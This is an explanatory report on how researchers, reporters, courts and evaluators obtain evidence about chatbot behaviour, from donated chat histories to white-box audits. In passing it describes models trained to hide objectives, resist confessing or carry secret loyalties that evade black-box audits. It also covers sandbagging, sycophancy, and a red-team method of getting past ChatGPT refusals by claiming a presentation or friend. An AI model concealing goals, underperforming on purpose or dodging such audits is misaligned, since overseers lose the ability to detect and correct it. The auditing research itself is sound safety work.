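ChatGPT lets users export their whole history, and some people give theirs to researchers. For *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), 36 undergraduates at a public university in the north-eastern United States each handed over a full export for $10. The records come from the real product, and the students couldn't pick out only the flattering conversations. But the students averaged only 45 sessions each, about 1,600 in all, so a failure that occurs in 1 session out of 10,000 would have about a 15% chance of appearing.

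In Europe, researchers can use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) recruited 300 people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. They requested their ChatGPT data and shared it with the researchers. Their conversations lasted 16.6 hours on average, compared with 0.2 hours in WildChat-4.8M. This presumably counts all the time between the first message and the last, including days when nobody was typing. A few chats that stayed open for months could therefore account for much of the average. Still, it suggests that people return to old ChatGPT conversations, which WildChat hardly captures.

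For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through the crowdsourcing site Clickworker and collected their complete chat histories. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examines the safety of the health advice ChatGPT gave the same volunteers. It describes them as a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit and willing to share their history for money. Users in India made up 44.5% of the sample.

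Software in each participant's browser removed names and contact details before any data left their computer. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella still decided against publishing the text, because several years of life events can identify a person even without a name. Academics can apply to use a defined part of the data for a stated purpose if they agree not to identify anyone or pass the data on. These restrictions make the findings harder to check than WildChat's. Donors can consent only for themselves, but their chats may describe relatives, patients or former partners.

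Donated chat histories can also partly make up for tests that nobody ran at the time. An export made in October contains September's conversations, with their dates and, in the four-country study, information about the model. A researcher could check how often the model agreed with users' mistakes and compare the months. The comparison would be rough, since donors discuss different things in different months, but no other outside source allows it.

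Studies of harm usually start from people who report it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed logs from 19 people who believed a chatbot had damaged them psychologically. Some answered a survey and others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The study excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, which was reasonable for examining how delusional conversations develop. But this means the logs can't show how common such conversations are, or how many people had similar ones and came to no harm. Some participants had also given their logs to reporters, so a paper and a newspaper story that seem to confirm each other may describe the same person.

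*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) draws on 145 transcripts donated by users of Replika and Character.AI, two AI companion services. Researchers started with 553 and removed very short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. Donors chose which conversations to share. The transcripts also lack the settings behind each companion, and users write many of Character.AI's personas, so a reader often can't tell whether a bad reply came from the company's choices or another user's.

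### What the companies count

The companies can study their users' conversations without recruiting anyone. OpenAI's 2025 paper, also called *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues), drew on about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. Software removed personal information, and then a language model sorted the messages by topic and purpose without the researchers reading them. By June 2025 about 73% of messages were unrelated to work, and about 1.9% concerned relationships or personal reflection.

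The team's main check on the automated labels was to compare them with human labels of messages from WildChat. People were free to read those messages, but they came from outside ChatGPT, the product being studied. The sample also excluded people who had opted out of training, people who said they were under 18, and conversations that users had deleted. These are sensible privacy rules, but excluding minors means the paper can't be used to answer questions about teenagers.

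Anthropic built a system called Clio to study use of Claude, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in 2024. It works in four steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short summary or answers a set question about it, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups conversations whose summaries are similar.
3. A model gives each group a title and a description, again without private details.
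4. The system discards groups with too few users or conversations and arranges the rest into broader categories.

Anthropic's tool Clio sorts chats into groups, and analysts see the groups but not the conversations. Their first large study covered a million chats. When Anthropic tested Clio on invented conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the pattern of topics with 94% accuracy.

The Anthropic Economic Index, which began in February 2025, uses this method to match Claude conversations to a US government list of work tasks. In the first study, by Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, about 37% of conversations involved computing and mathematical work. Anthropic publishes the counts, so an economist can recalculate the totals or combine them with wage data, but outsiders cannot check whether Clio classified a given conversation correctly.

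The privacy rule in Clio's last step can also hide rare harms. If only a handful of people discuss something distinctive, the system drops their group, because publishing a description of it might identify them. A conversation like Brooks's might disappear that way, or end up in a large group with an innocent title such as "help with mathematics". In the first step, Anthropic could have the model check whether the assistant had confirmed a mistake, and then count the answers across all groups. An outsider can run the same method on WildChat, but can't use it to ask new questions about Claude's real conversations.

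OpenAI has already studied questions of that kind with the MIT Media Lab. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used about 36 million automated classifications of more than 3 million conversations to look for signs of emotional engagement. It also surveyed over 4,000 users and randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT for 28 days. It found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges, a pattern that an average over all conversations would have hidden.

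OpenAI could therefore count confirmed false beliefs without a new source of data, but it would need a reliable grader and would have to choose to run it. It would also decide whether to publish the result. Outsiders mostly depend on what the companies choose to measure, apart from the EU's right of access for vetted researchers, which covers large online platforms.

### How reporters get evidence

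Reporters often get transcripts from users or their families, and they can also find chats that users have exposed by accident. In July 2025 Fast Company reported that Google's search results included nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations, some with very personal details. Users had ticked a box that made the chats discoverable, and OpenAI soon withdrew the option. In August Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok. Leaks like these are poor samples because they contain only chats that somebody chose to share. The users also never agreed to take part in research.

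A reporter or campaign group that has no transcripts can create some. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did this for *Fake Friend* (2025). Its researchers opened ChatGPT accounts as three invented 13-year-olds, one interested in self-harm, one in extreme dieting and one in drugs and alcohol. ChatGPT sometimes gave the accounts harmful advice within minutes. When it refused, the researchers could often get an answer by saying the information was for a presentation or a friend. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the exchanges, which provided an outside check on the findings.

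The researchers then sent each of 60 prompts to OpenAI's API 20 times and classed 53% of the 1,200 replies as harmful. That figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT gives real teenagers harmful advice, because the study used only 60 prompts, all written to invite harm, and the API requests didn't come from an account with a child's date of birth. The conversations through the three accounts are better evidence about the product. They show that its protections for teenagers could fail, but not whether OpenAI knew this.

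Jeff Horwitz's August 2025 report for Reuters, *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, offer false medical info*, drew on an internal Meta document he had obtained. The document, more than 200 pages long, set out what the company's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behaviour from its chatbots. The rules allowed a chatbot to engage a child in romantic conversation. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

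A companion story by Horwitz reported that the rules permitted a chatbot to tell someone that late-stage colon cancer is typically treated with healing crystals, because Meta did not require information to be accurate. A tester who got this reply would probably have reported it as a malfunction, but the document showed that Meta had considered such a reply and decided to allow it.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters sent questions, the company removed the passages about romantic conversations with children, and a spokesman, Andy Stone, called those examples erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. Meta also conceded that it had enforced its policies inconsistently. A reporter with the document would still need usage logs to know how often the chatbots had behaved this way and how many children were affected. Documents like this usually reach reporters through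 insiders, who may lose their jobs unless whistleblower law protects them.

### The claims in Raine v. OpenAI

A lawsuit can bring together a user's conversations and a company's records. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Their lawyers write in the *First Amended Complaint* that the family found the conversations by searching Adam's devices after his death, and that ChatGPT's role would otherwise have remained hidden.

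A complaint sets out what one side intends to prove. The Raines accuse OpenAI of detecting their son's crisis as it developed and doing nothing to stop the conversations. A court would have to settle several things before accepting that:

| What the family alleges | What remains to be settled |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90% | Whether the scores existed at the time, and whether anybody saw them |
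| Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025 | Whether any system added up one user's flags over time |
| ChatGPT's memory recorded that he was 16 | Whether the safety systems could use what was in the memory |
| A photograph he sent in the last conversation scored 0% for self-harm risk | Whether the system judged the image without the messages around it |
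| GPT-4o got a perfect score on self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested single questions, and 73.5% in longer conversations | When OpenAI first ran the longer test |

The source of the flag scores matters most in judging what the company knew. The lawyers describe the scores as records from OpenAI's own monitoring, but the passage doesn't explain how the lawyers obtained them. They also refer to the Moderation API, which OpenAI offers to outside developers. Anyone with the transcripts could run the messages through it afterwards, much as Steven Adler ran OpenAI's classifiers on Brooks's conversation. If the scores were calculated after the death, they would show that OpenAI had a tool capable of spotting many of the messages. Scores from the company's logs would show that its systems did spot them, but not that any employee knew.

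Readers also have nothing to compare the 377 flags with. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users, more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate doesn't show how many of those users set off hundreds of flags over several months. If very few did, it would be much harder to argue that the company couldn't have picked Adam out.

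The longer test appears in a document that OpenAI published in August 2025, four months after his death, so it doesn't show what the company knew while he was alive. In a blog post that month, OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The Raines treat this as an admission that it had known for a while, but the sentence they quote gives no date. Other parts of the complaint rely on press reports, including the claim that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into a week. A newspaper article and the complaint may therefore not be independent sources for that claim.

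### OpenAI's reply and the sealed chats

OpenAI answered in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that a full reading of his chats showed it hadn't caused his death. The company also pointed to risk factors that he had described as predating his use of ChatGPT by several years. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reported that the company attributed his injuries at least partly to misuse, because its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response disturbing and objected that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to work.

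Both sides' facts may be right. ChatGPT could have recommended help 100 times and given dangerous replies in between, and according to the family's own complaint, it sometimes added crisis resources before continuing. OpenAI argues that the family quoted the chats selectively, and it has given the court more of them under seal. Sealing protects the privacy of the dead teenager and the people he wrote about, but it also prevents the public from judging which side's selection is fairer.

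In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death cases against OpenAI in California's state courts and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Raine and Brooks cases both appear in the court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). By August the trial judge, Ethan Schulman, had approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco on 1 December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*. One father, Charbel Habib, told KQED that two words about human flourishing came up 32 times in three of his late son's sessions with ChatGPT. Eight state attorneys general also announced suits in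 October 2026, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

Discovery is the most valuable stage for outsiders, because each side must hand over relevant documents and witnesses answer questions under oath. It could establish where the Raines' flag scores came from and whether staff discussed them. It can also give access to ordinary conversations on a scale no volunteer study matches. In January 2026, a federal judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI upheld an order requiring the company to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The users weren't parties to the case and hadn't volunteered their conversations. The newspaper's lawyers and experts can study the logs for the case, but they can't publish them or use them to find out whether ChatGPT confirms false beliefs.

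Discovery helps the public only if the evidence comes out in open court or a judge unseals it. Companies can avoid this disclosure by settling. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle suits by several families over harm to teenagers, before a jury had heard the evidence.

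## What each deeper level of access reveals

Donated chats, leaks and court files reach outsiders without much planning by the company. A company can also agree to give outsiders more access in stages, most of which stop well short of handing over the model. Each stage lets outsiders answer new questions, but the deepest access isn't always the most useful. Someone who wants to know why an assistant began agreeing with false beliefs may learn more from a change log than from the model's weights.

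### Old versions, unprotected versions and full reasoning

The simplest access a company can offer is to keep old versions available. If September's assistant is still available in October, a researcher can run the same 200 prompts on both versions, even if nobody ran them in September. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) recommended that companies keep older models available after newer ones come out, so that other people can repeat a study.

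Testers learn more from each request if they can see the probabilities a model assigns to words. Suppose a prompt asks for a one-word answer and the model gives "yes" a 3% chance. A tester who can only read replies might see 6 yeses in 200 tries, which fits a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 6%. A tester who can read the probability gets 3% from a single request. This works less well for ordinary conversation, where an assistant can agree with someone in thousands of different wordings. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that researchers have also used word probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, so companies have a reason to withhold them.

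A company can also give outsiders the model with some of its protections removed. A helpful-only version hasn't had the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The company can separately switch off the filters that check what users type and what the model writes. Someone who asks the public product for dangerous instructions and gets none can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge, refused to share it, or wrote an answer that a filter then blocked. Removing the protections one at a time helps outsiders tell these cases apart.

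For the false-beliefs question, checkpoints (versions of the model saved at successive stages of training) are probably more useful than a helpful-only version. A tester could run the same prompts on each checkpoint. If agreement with users' mistakes jumps between two of them, something the company did in between probably caused it, and the tester knows which weeks of records to ask for.

The full chain of thought helps an evaluator judge whether a model failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it chose not to. Final answers alone leave out a lot, since Young found that models mention a hint they were given far more often in their reasoning than in their answers. For example, an assistant's reasoning might include a remark that the user seems upset and wouldn't welcome a correction. Models also leave things that influenced them out of their reasoning, so a tester should treat the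 remark as a lead and check it with repeated chats.

Charnock and colleagues class raw chains of thought and helpful-only versions as black-box access, although other writers would call raw chains of thought grey-box. Readers of an evaluation therefore need to know exactly what the evaluator saw, not just the access label.

### Retraining and looking inside

Developers try to remove harmful abilities through further training, but the abilities often remain in the model. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. An evaluator who can retrain a model can therefore look for abilities that prompting doesn't bring out. This matters most when customers can also retrain the model or download its weights. Retraining is less useful for studying an assistant's habit of agreeing with people, because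 the retrained model isn't the one the public uses. But if a developer claims to have trained the habit out, a researcher could measure how many examples it takes to bring it back.

With the weights, an evaluator can also compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input would alter the output. Software can use them to search for inputs that make the model fail, including some that look like gibberish and that a person writing prompts by hand would be very unlikely to try. But outsiders can sometimes use this method without the target's weights. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running the search on an open model and then trying the result on the closed one.

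Looking inside a model can also reveal information missing from its answers. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers questioned a model trained to keep the user's gender secret. It answered that it had no information about the user's gender, but its internal signals pointed strongly to "female". The researchers chose this example for clarity, so it shows that the method can work, but not how often.

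When an assistant agrees with a user that vaccines contain tracking chips, it may have learned the myth as fact, or it may represent the claim as false and agree anyway. Internal signals could help show which, but a tester with an ordinary account can often find out by asking the question neutrally in a new chat. If the assistant says no there, it had the right answer available.

### Data, records and staff

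Testers were uneasy about the April 2025 sycophancy update, and OpenAI released it anyway. To learn this kind of thing, an outsider needs documents or somebody who was there, because the model's weights contain no record of it. Internal test results would show whether the company had measured the model's agreement with false beliefs before release, and an evaluator who has read them can spend their time on whatever the company didn't test.

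*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluations haven't given evaluators access to developers' live internal systems. Outsiders start from a worse position after an incident. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats an outside regulator as the typical black-box investigator, who needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to get further access. It uses "grey-box" to mean access to the system prompts, usage logs and tool records that a business holds when it deploys another company's model, rather than access to word probabilities. Those records would be far more useful than word probabilities for investigating a change in behaviour last month.

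| Access | What it adds to the false-beliefs question |
|---|---|
| Old versions | Whether October's assistant agrees with mistakes more often than September's |
| Word probabilities | Small changes in short answers, from few requests |
| Filters off, checkpoints | Which protection or training stage changed the rate |
| Full chain of thought | Leads on what tipped a reply towards agreement |
| Retraining | How easily the habit returns after a fix |
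| Weights and activations | Whether the model represents a claim as false while agreeing with it |
| Data, records and staff | What the company rewarded, what it knew, and who approved the release |

### Which arguments need the weights

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper in early 2024, outside auditors of leading models had, as far as the public knew, been given only black-box access and a few documents. The paper makes several arguments against this practice, but only some of them are reasons to give auditors white-box access.

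A model has so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter, and black-box tests have missed jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). White-box access helps because evaluators can use gradients to direct the search. They can also change the model's activations directly, which is sometimes easier than finding the words that would produce the same failure. Auditors need this access less when they are estimating an average failure rate across ordinary conversations than when they are looking for the worst thing a model might do.

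Casper and colleagues also object that a black-box tester can't study the parts of a system separately, such as its input and output filters. To separate out the filters, the company only has to run the model with them off. They add that results depend on the tester's choice of prompts, and that a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. Training data and internal test results would help the tester choose better prompts, and the tester can keep the prompts secret without anyone's permission.

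The need to explain a model's decisions is a stronger reason to look inside it. Outsiders who vary a model's inputs to infer why it made a decision often get misleading answers, and models' own explanations are unreliable too. Casper and colleagues also argue that black-box tests offer little help with repairs, because training a model on its failures can leave the root cause in place. But repairs are a good reason for the developer to use the weights, which it already has, and only a weak reason to give them to an outsider.

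Their best argument is that no finite number of queries can show that a failure never happens. In their example, an auditor worries that a model is sycophantic and panders to users' politics. If nobody could tell from the model's internal signals whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be strong evidence against this kind of pandering.

The logic is sound, but a capable model would rarely pass, since following a conversation usually means keeping track of what the other person has said. A model could also fail the test and still treat everyone alike. The test is no use for false beliefs, because an assistant has to register what the user believes to correct it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect and that nobody has yet scaled up the more thorough analysis.

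Outsiders can also learn from a developer's training data, records of who rated the model's answers, and other documents without access to the model itself. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful material and images of child abuse that others had overlooked. Knowing who rated a model's answers during training can suggest which biases it picked up. Documents show how a developer responded to bad test results, and having to produce them may discourage it from taking risks.

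Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They warn that a weak audit can do harm by falsely reassuring the public, and they ask auditors to state what access they had.

### What researchers said they needed

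Bucknall and Trager analysed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers in 2023 to learn how access affects research. Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 studied models that the researchers' own organisation had built. Only one of the 18 academic papers did, while 10 used open models and 5 used an API.

The access researchers needed depended on their field. People who evaluated models' behaviour mostly sent prompts and read replies. They told Bucknall and Trager that they could still do plenty of useful work that way, although a university might not be able to afford enough replies. One researcher who studied models' inner workings said "you'd need everything", and none of the 25 papers on that subject relied on an API alone.

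Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access influenced which projects they took on. Eight complained about missing information, which is often the easiest thing for a company to provide. One author had published explanations for a model's behaviour that assumed its developer had trained it with human feedback. Several credible sources then told the author that it hadn't, which made the explanations irrelevant. The developer could have prevented this with one accurate sentence about how it trained the model.

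Bucknall and Trager proposed a research API, a version of the ordinary API with five additions:

- clear information about which model is answering, its size, its training data and how the company adjusted it
- word probabilities, and control over how the system picks each word
- versions that stay available after newer ones come out
- retraining on the researcher's own examples
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size or amount of later training

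A researcher with access to two models that differ only in whether the company trained them on user ratings could test whether that training made the model agree with false beliefs more often. Trusted researchers would get more access than others, perhaps after signing confidentiality agreements, and a board independent of the company's own research could decide who qualified. Bucknall and Trager accept that such agreements might stop researchers from publishing results that depend on sensitive details.

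Twelve interviews are too few to establish how common a view is. The sample of papers also leans towards the interests of AI companies, because it began with work from five AI organisations and grew to include papers that cited that work. The proposal predates commercial models that write long hidden reasoning, so it doesn't mention chains of thought. Internal test results aren't on the list either.

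### Three levels along three dimensions

Charnock and colleagues describe access for evaluators who test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with cyberattacks. They distinguish between access to the model, information about it and time, which people often confuse. They use these to define three levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the one below, and match the levels to phrases in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

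| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, filters on or off | Adds retraining on the evaluator's data, word probabilities, the filters' responses | Adds activations, gradients, freer retraining, direct access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt, topics in and left out of the training data, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Adds tool and sampling settings, a detailed account of test methods | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds |
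| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A large jump in capability | A bigger jump still, where the release depends on the results |

Separating the dimensions makes it easier to see where an evaluation fell short. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is too short for AL1 regardless of what they could see. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can find obvious problems but usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. Extra documents are also of little use to evaluators who don't have time to read them.

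They report that, as of January 2026, no company had given outside evaluators white-box access to a closed model. They relied on public information, so they may have missed cases where evaluators had more access. They consider AL2 clearly within companies' reach.

Even AL3 doesn't list usage logs or staff interviews. That is understandable in a scheme for testing models before release, when no logs exist. But someone with everything in AL3 might still not know how often an assistant confirms real users' mistakes.

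### A planted objective and four teams

Types of access are hard to compare on a commercial model because nobody knows what there is to find. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues avoided this problem in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) by building a model with a hidden objective and asking people who didn't know the objective to look for it.

During training, developers often use a reward model, a program that scores replies in place of a human judge, and reward models have flaws. The team first trained a language model on invented documents describing such flaws, for example a supposed preference for recipes containing chocolate. It then trained the model to exploit some of them. The model also exploited flaws that appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. The team also trained it to conceal this aim.

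Four teams then investigated the model for worrying behaviour and its causes. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only use an API, didn't. Simply asking the model didn't work. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke the model into revealing the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can often recognise.

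The result supports the case for deeper access, but four teams is a very small sample. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the API team would still have had a one-in-four chance of being that team. All three successful teams had both weights and data, so the contest can't show which of the two they needed.

The results are also harder to apply to real audits because the objective was planted. The model had learned it from documents that described it, which a search of the training data could find. A flaw that emerges by accident, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy, may leave no such explicit evidence. The teams also knew they were taking part in an exercise, whereas an auditor of a commercial model has to decide when to stop looking without knowing whether there is anything to find.

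### Auditing tests in 2026

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the investigator instead, which let them run the game more than 11,000 times. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to resist confessing it. The agent investigated each version with 13 different sets of tools and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

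The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat. Its three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. All three were black-box and used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. White-box tools helped with some model versions but made the agent slightly worse on those trained hardest not to confess.

One of the best tools gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Some versions of the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When made to write as the user, these versions invented people who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent a clue about where to look. Customers can't do this in a chat window, so "black-box" here covers much more access than the public gets.

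Another planted behaviour, deferring to users even when they are wrong, is close to the false-beliefs question. The agent identified it in 17 of 64 runs with ordinary chat, and in 41 of 64 when it could also read transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that holds longer and more varied conversations with a model.

AuditBench measures how well one agent, running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, used the tools. The agent often misread the output of white-box tools or followed false leads. Human experts or a more capable agent might learn more from the same data. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop on their own.

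Black-box methods did much worse in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026). Lamerton and Roger trained versions of the open model Qwen to encourage extreme acts, such as sabotage, that would benefit one politician. The models were meant to do this only when a user already held extreme views that favoured that politician, and to refuse otherwise. In conversations written to trigger the behaviour, the models encouraged such acts about 70% of the time.

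Five black-box techniques, with 30 replies for each technique and model, found nothing when the auditor knew only that models can have secret loyalties, or even when the auditor knew what kind of user set off the behaviour. When the auditor knew which politician the model favoured, which a real auditor seldom would, the best result was 17%.

Checking the training data worked much better and required no access to the weights. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate a random sample of 100 training conversations by how worrying they were. It picked out planted examples even when they were a small share of the data, though less precisely. But the planted conversations openly encouraged extremism, and a monitor might miss data that taught the same loyalty more subtly.

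The two studies differ mainly in how often the hidden behaviour appears. Flattery turns up in ordinary replies, so an auditor who asks enough questions will see it. A loyalty that appears only with one kind of user and one politician can stay hidden through thousands of chats. Deliberate underperformance on tests may also be hard to detect from outside. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify the models that did this.

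### When good black-box testing is enough

Some evidence suggests that a capable auditor doesn't need a model's weights. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted a flaw, such as underestimating the risk for one group, in each of 24 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes. GPT-6 Astra, working only from the models' predictions, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script the researchers wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws. Astra also described two clean neural networks, and its descriptions accounted for 95.1% of the variation in their predictions when it had the weights and 94.7% when it didn't.

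An auditor can explore these models fairly completely because they take only 25 facts about a patient and return a number, but can hardly explore a chatbot, which accepts any text. Astra also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of the reported problems that the researchers could check, 60% failed a test they had set in advance, although most of those were real but small.

Company staff have to arrange and supervise deep access, often just before a release. An evaluator could also leak what they learn, misuse a helpful-only version of the model, or carry know-how from one company to another. Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards from other industries could manage most of these problems. Computing is a separate expense. *AI Integrity* (2026) notes that a comprehensive audit is expensive because leading models have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters, but it still describes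 black-box tests as inadequate for finding backdoors.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much access it had to a model's internals. When the auditors estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, a fairness task, queries and computing power mattered more than internal access, but internal access was decisive for catching a developer that had swapped in a different answer.

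The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Access to one internal layer was crucial, but deeper layers added little. On kinds of lie the auditor hadn't trained on, seeing more layers sometimes didn't help, while more computing power still did. The first two tasks used small classifiers the researchers had built, so the exact trade-offs between access and computing power won't carry over to a commercial chatbot.

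Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can replace another, and give backdoors as an example of something that is very hard to find without looking inside the model. Goyal and colleagues find that more queries or computing can sometimes make up for less access. Both can be right because they consider different tasks. Measuring how often an assistant agrees with users' mistakes is more like the fairness task, since the result is an average over many queries. For that measurement, an auditor who can't get the weights could ask instead for a large free allowance of queries and a guarantee that old versions will stay available, which might be more useful than the weights.

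## Terms on which outside evaluators work

Evaluators who get deep access to a model usually sign a contract, which affects how much the public can learn from their work. METR, a non-profit that tests whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophes, has explained this with its own early projects. In 2023, when it was called ARC Evals, it tested versions of GPT-4 and Claude with the cooperation of the companies that built them, and some people took it for an auditor. It later posted a correction saying that nobody should consider it to have audited either model.

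METR described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations that didn't amount to oversight. It had signed non-disclosure agreements, so it was neither allowed nor required to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that its findings would influence a release. Its access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. With GPT-4, the testers couldn't retrain the model and never had the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems.

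In a contracted evaluation, the company and the evaluator negotiate five terms: what the evaluator can see, for how long, what it must keep secret, who approves publication and who pays. The company gets expert scrutiny and some public credit for inviting it, and the evaluator gets access that no customer can buy. One bad term can cancel out a good one. For example, three months of access to a model's full chain of thought does little for the public if the evaluator can't publish its findings.

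### What OpenAI's contracts require

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes sample clauses from its agreements with outside assessors. Assessors may publish their results as research if the publication isn't commercial, reveals none of OpenAI's confidential information and has OpenAI's written approval. The published clause doesn't limit the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse approval.

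The definition of confidential information is broad enough to cover the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement, so an assessor may need permission even to describe the conditions it worked under. It also covers the output of any model version that OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date. One of the sample agreements ends most of these restrictions after two years, but not those on trade secrets.

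Suppose an evaluator tests an unreleased assistant and finds that it endorses the user's false belief in 60 of 200 chats. OpenAI retrains it and releases a version that does so in 20. The evaluator can test the new version like any other customer, but the result for the old version is still confidential. Readers may never learn that the evaluator found a problem, or that OpenAI reduced it.

OpenAI offers all its assessors direct payment or free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the result. Some assessors decline the money. METR, as standard policy, refuses payment but accepts API credits.

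Some projects review OpenAI's methods instead of testing a model. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that work, so OpenAI asked assessors to examine its methods and results over several weeks. It then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Publishing these responses comes closer to Bovens's idea of accountability than publishing a summary of test scores, because the company had to answer specific criticisms.

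### Four engagements compared

METR now publishes the terms of its engagements along with its findings. Four METR documents show how much these terms vary: *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the summary of METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which concerns an attack on Hugging Face.

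| Engagement | What METR could see | Time | Company's say over the published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage risk report | Unredacted drafts, internal test data, written answers, one formal staff interview | About ten weeks | Anthropic reviewed METR's text under an NDA and changed nothing |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The final model, a "railfree" version, the full chain of thought, answers to a questionnaire | Before release | OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post |
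| Frontier Risk Report | Four companies' most capable internal models, with the full chain of thought, and non-public information about their use | A one-month window | No company could veto the report, but each controlled its own non-public information and could leave silently |
| Hugging Face attack | About 1,300 agent transcripts, the agents' messages, nine researchers | Six days at OpenAI | OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from an outline of the terms |

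All four evaluations concern catastrophic risks or misbehaving AI agents. An evaluator could use the same terms to study whether an assistant endorses false beliefs, but none of the four covered that.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

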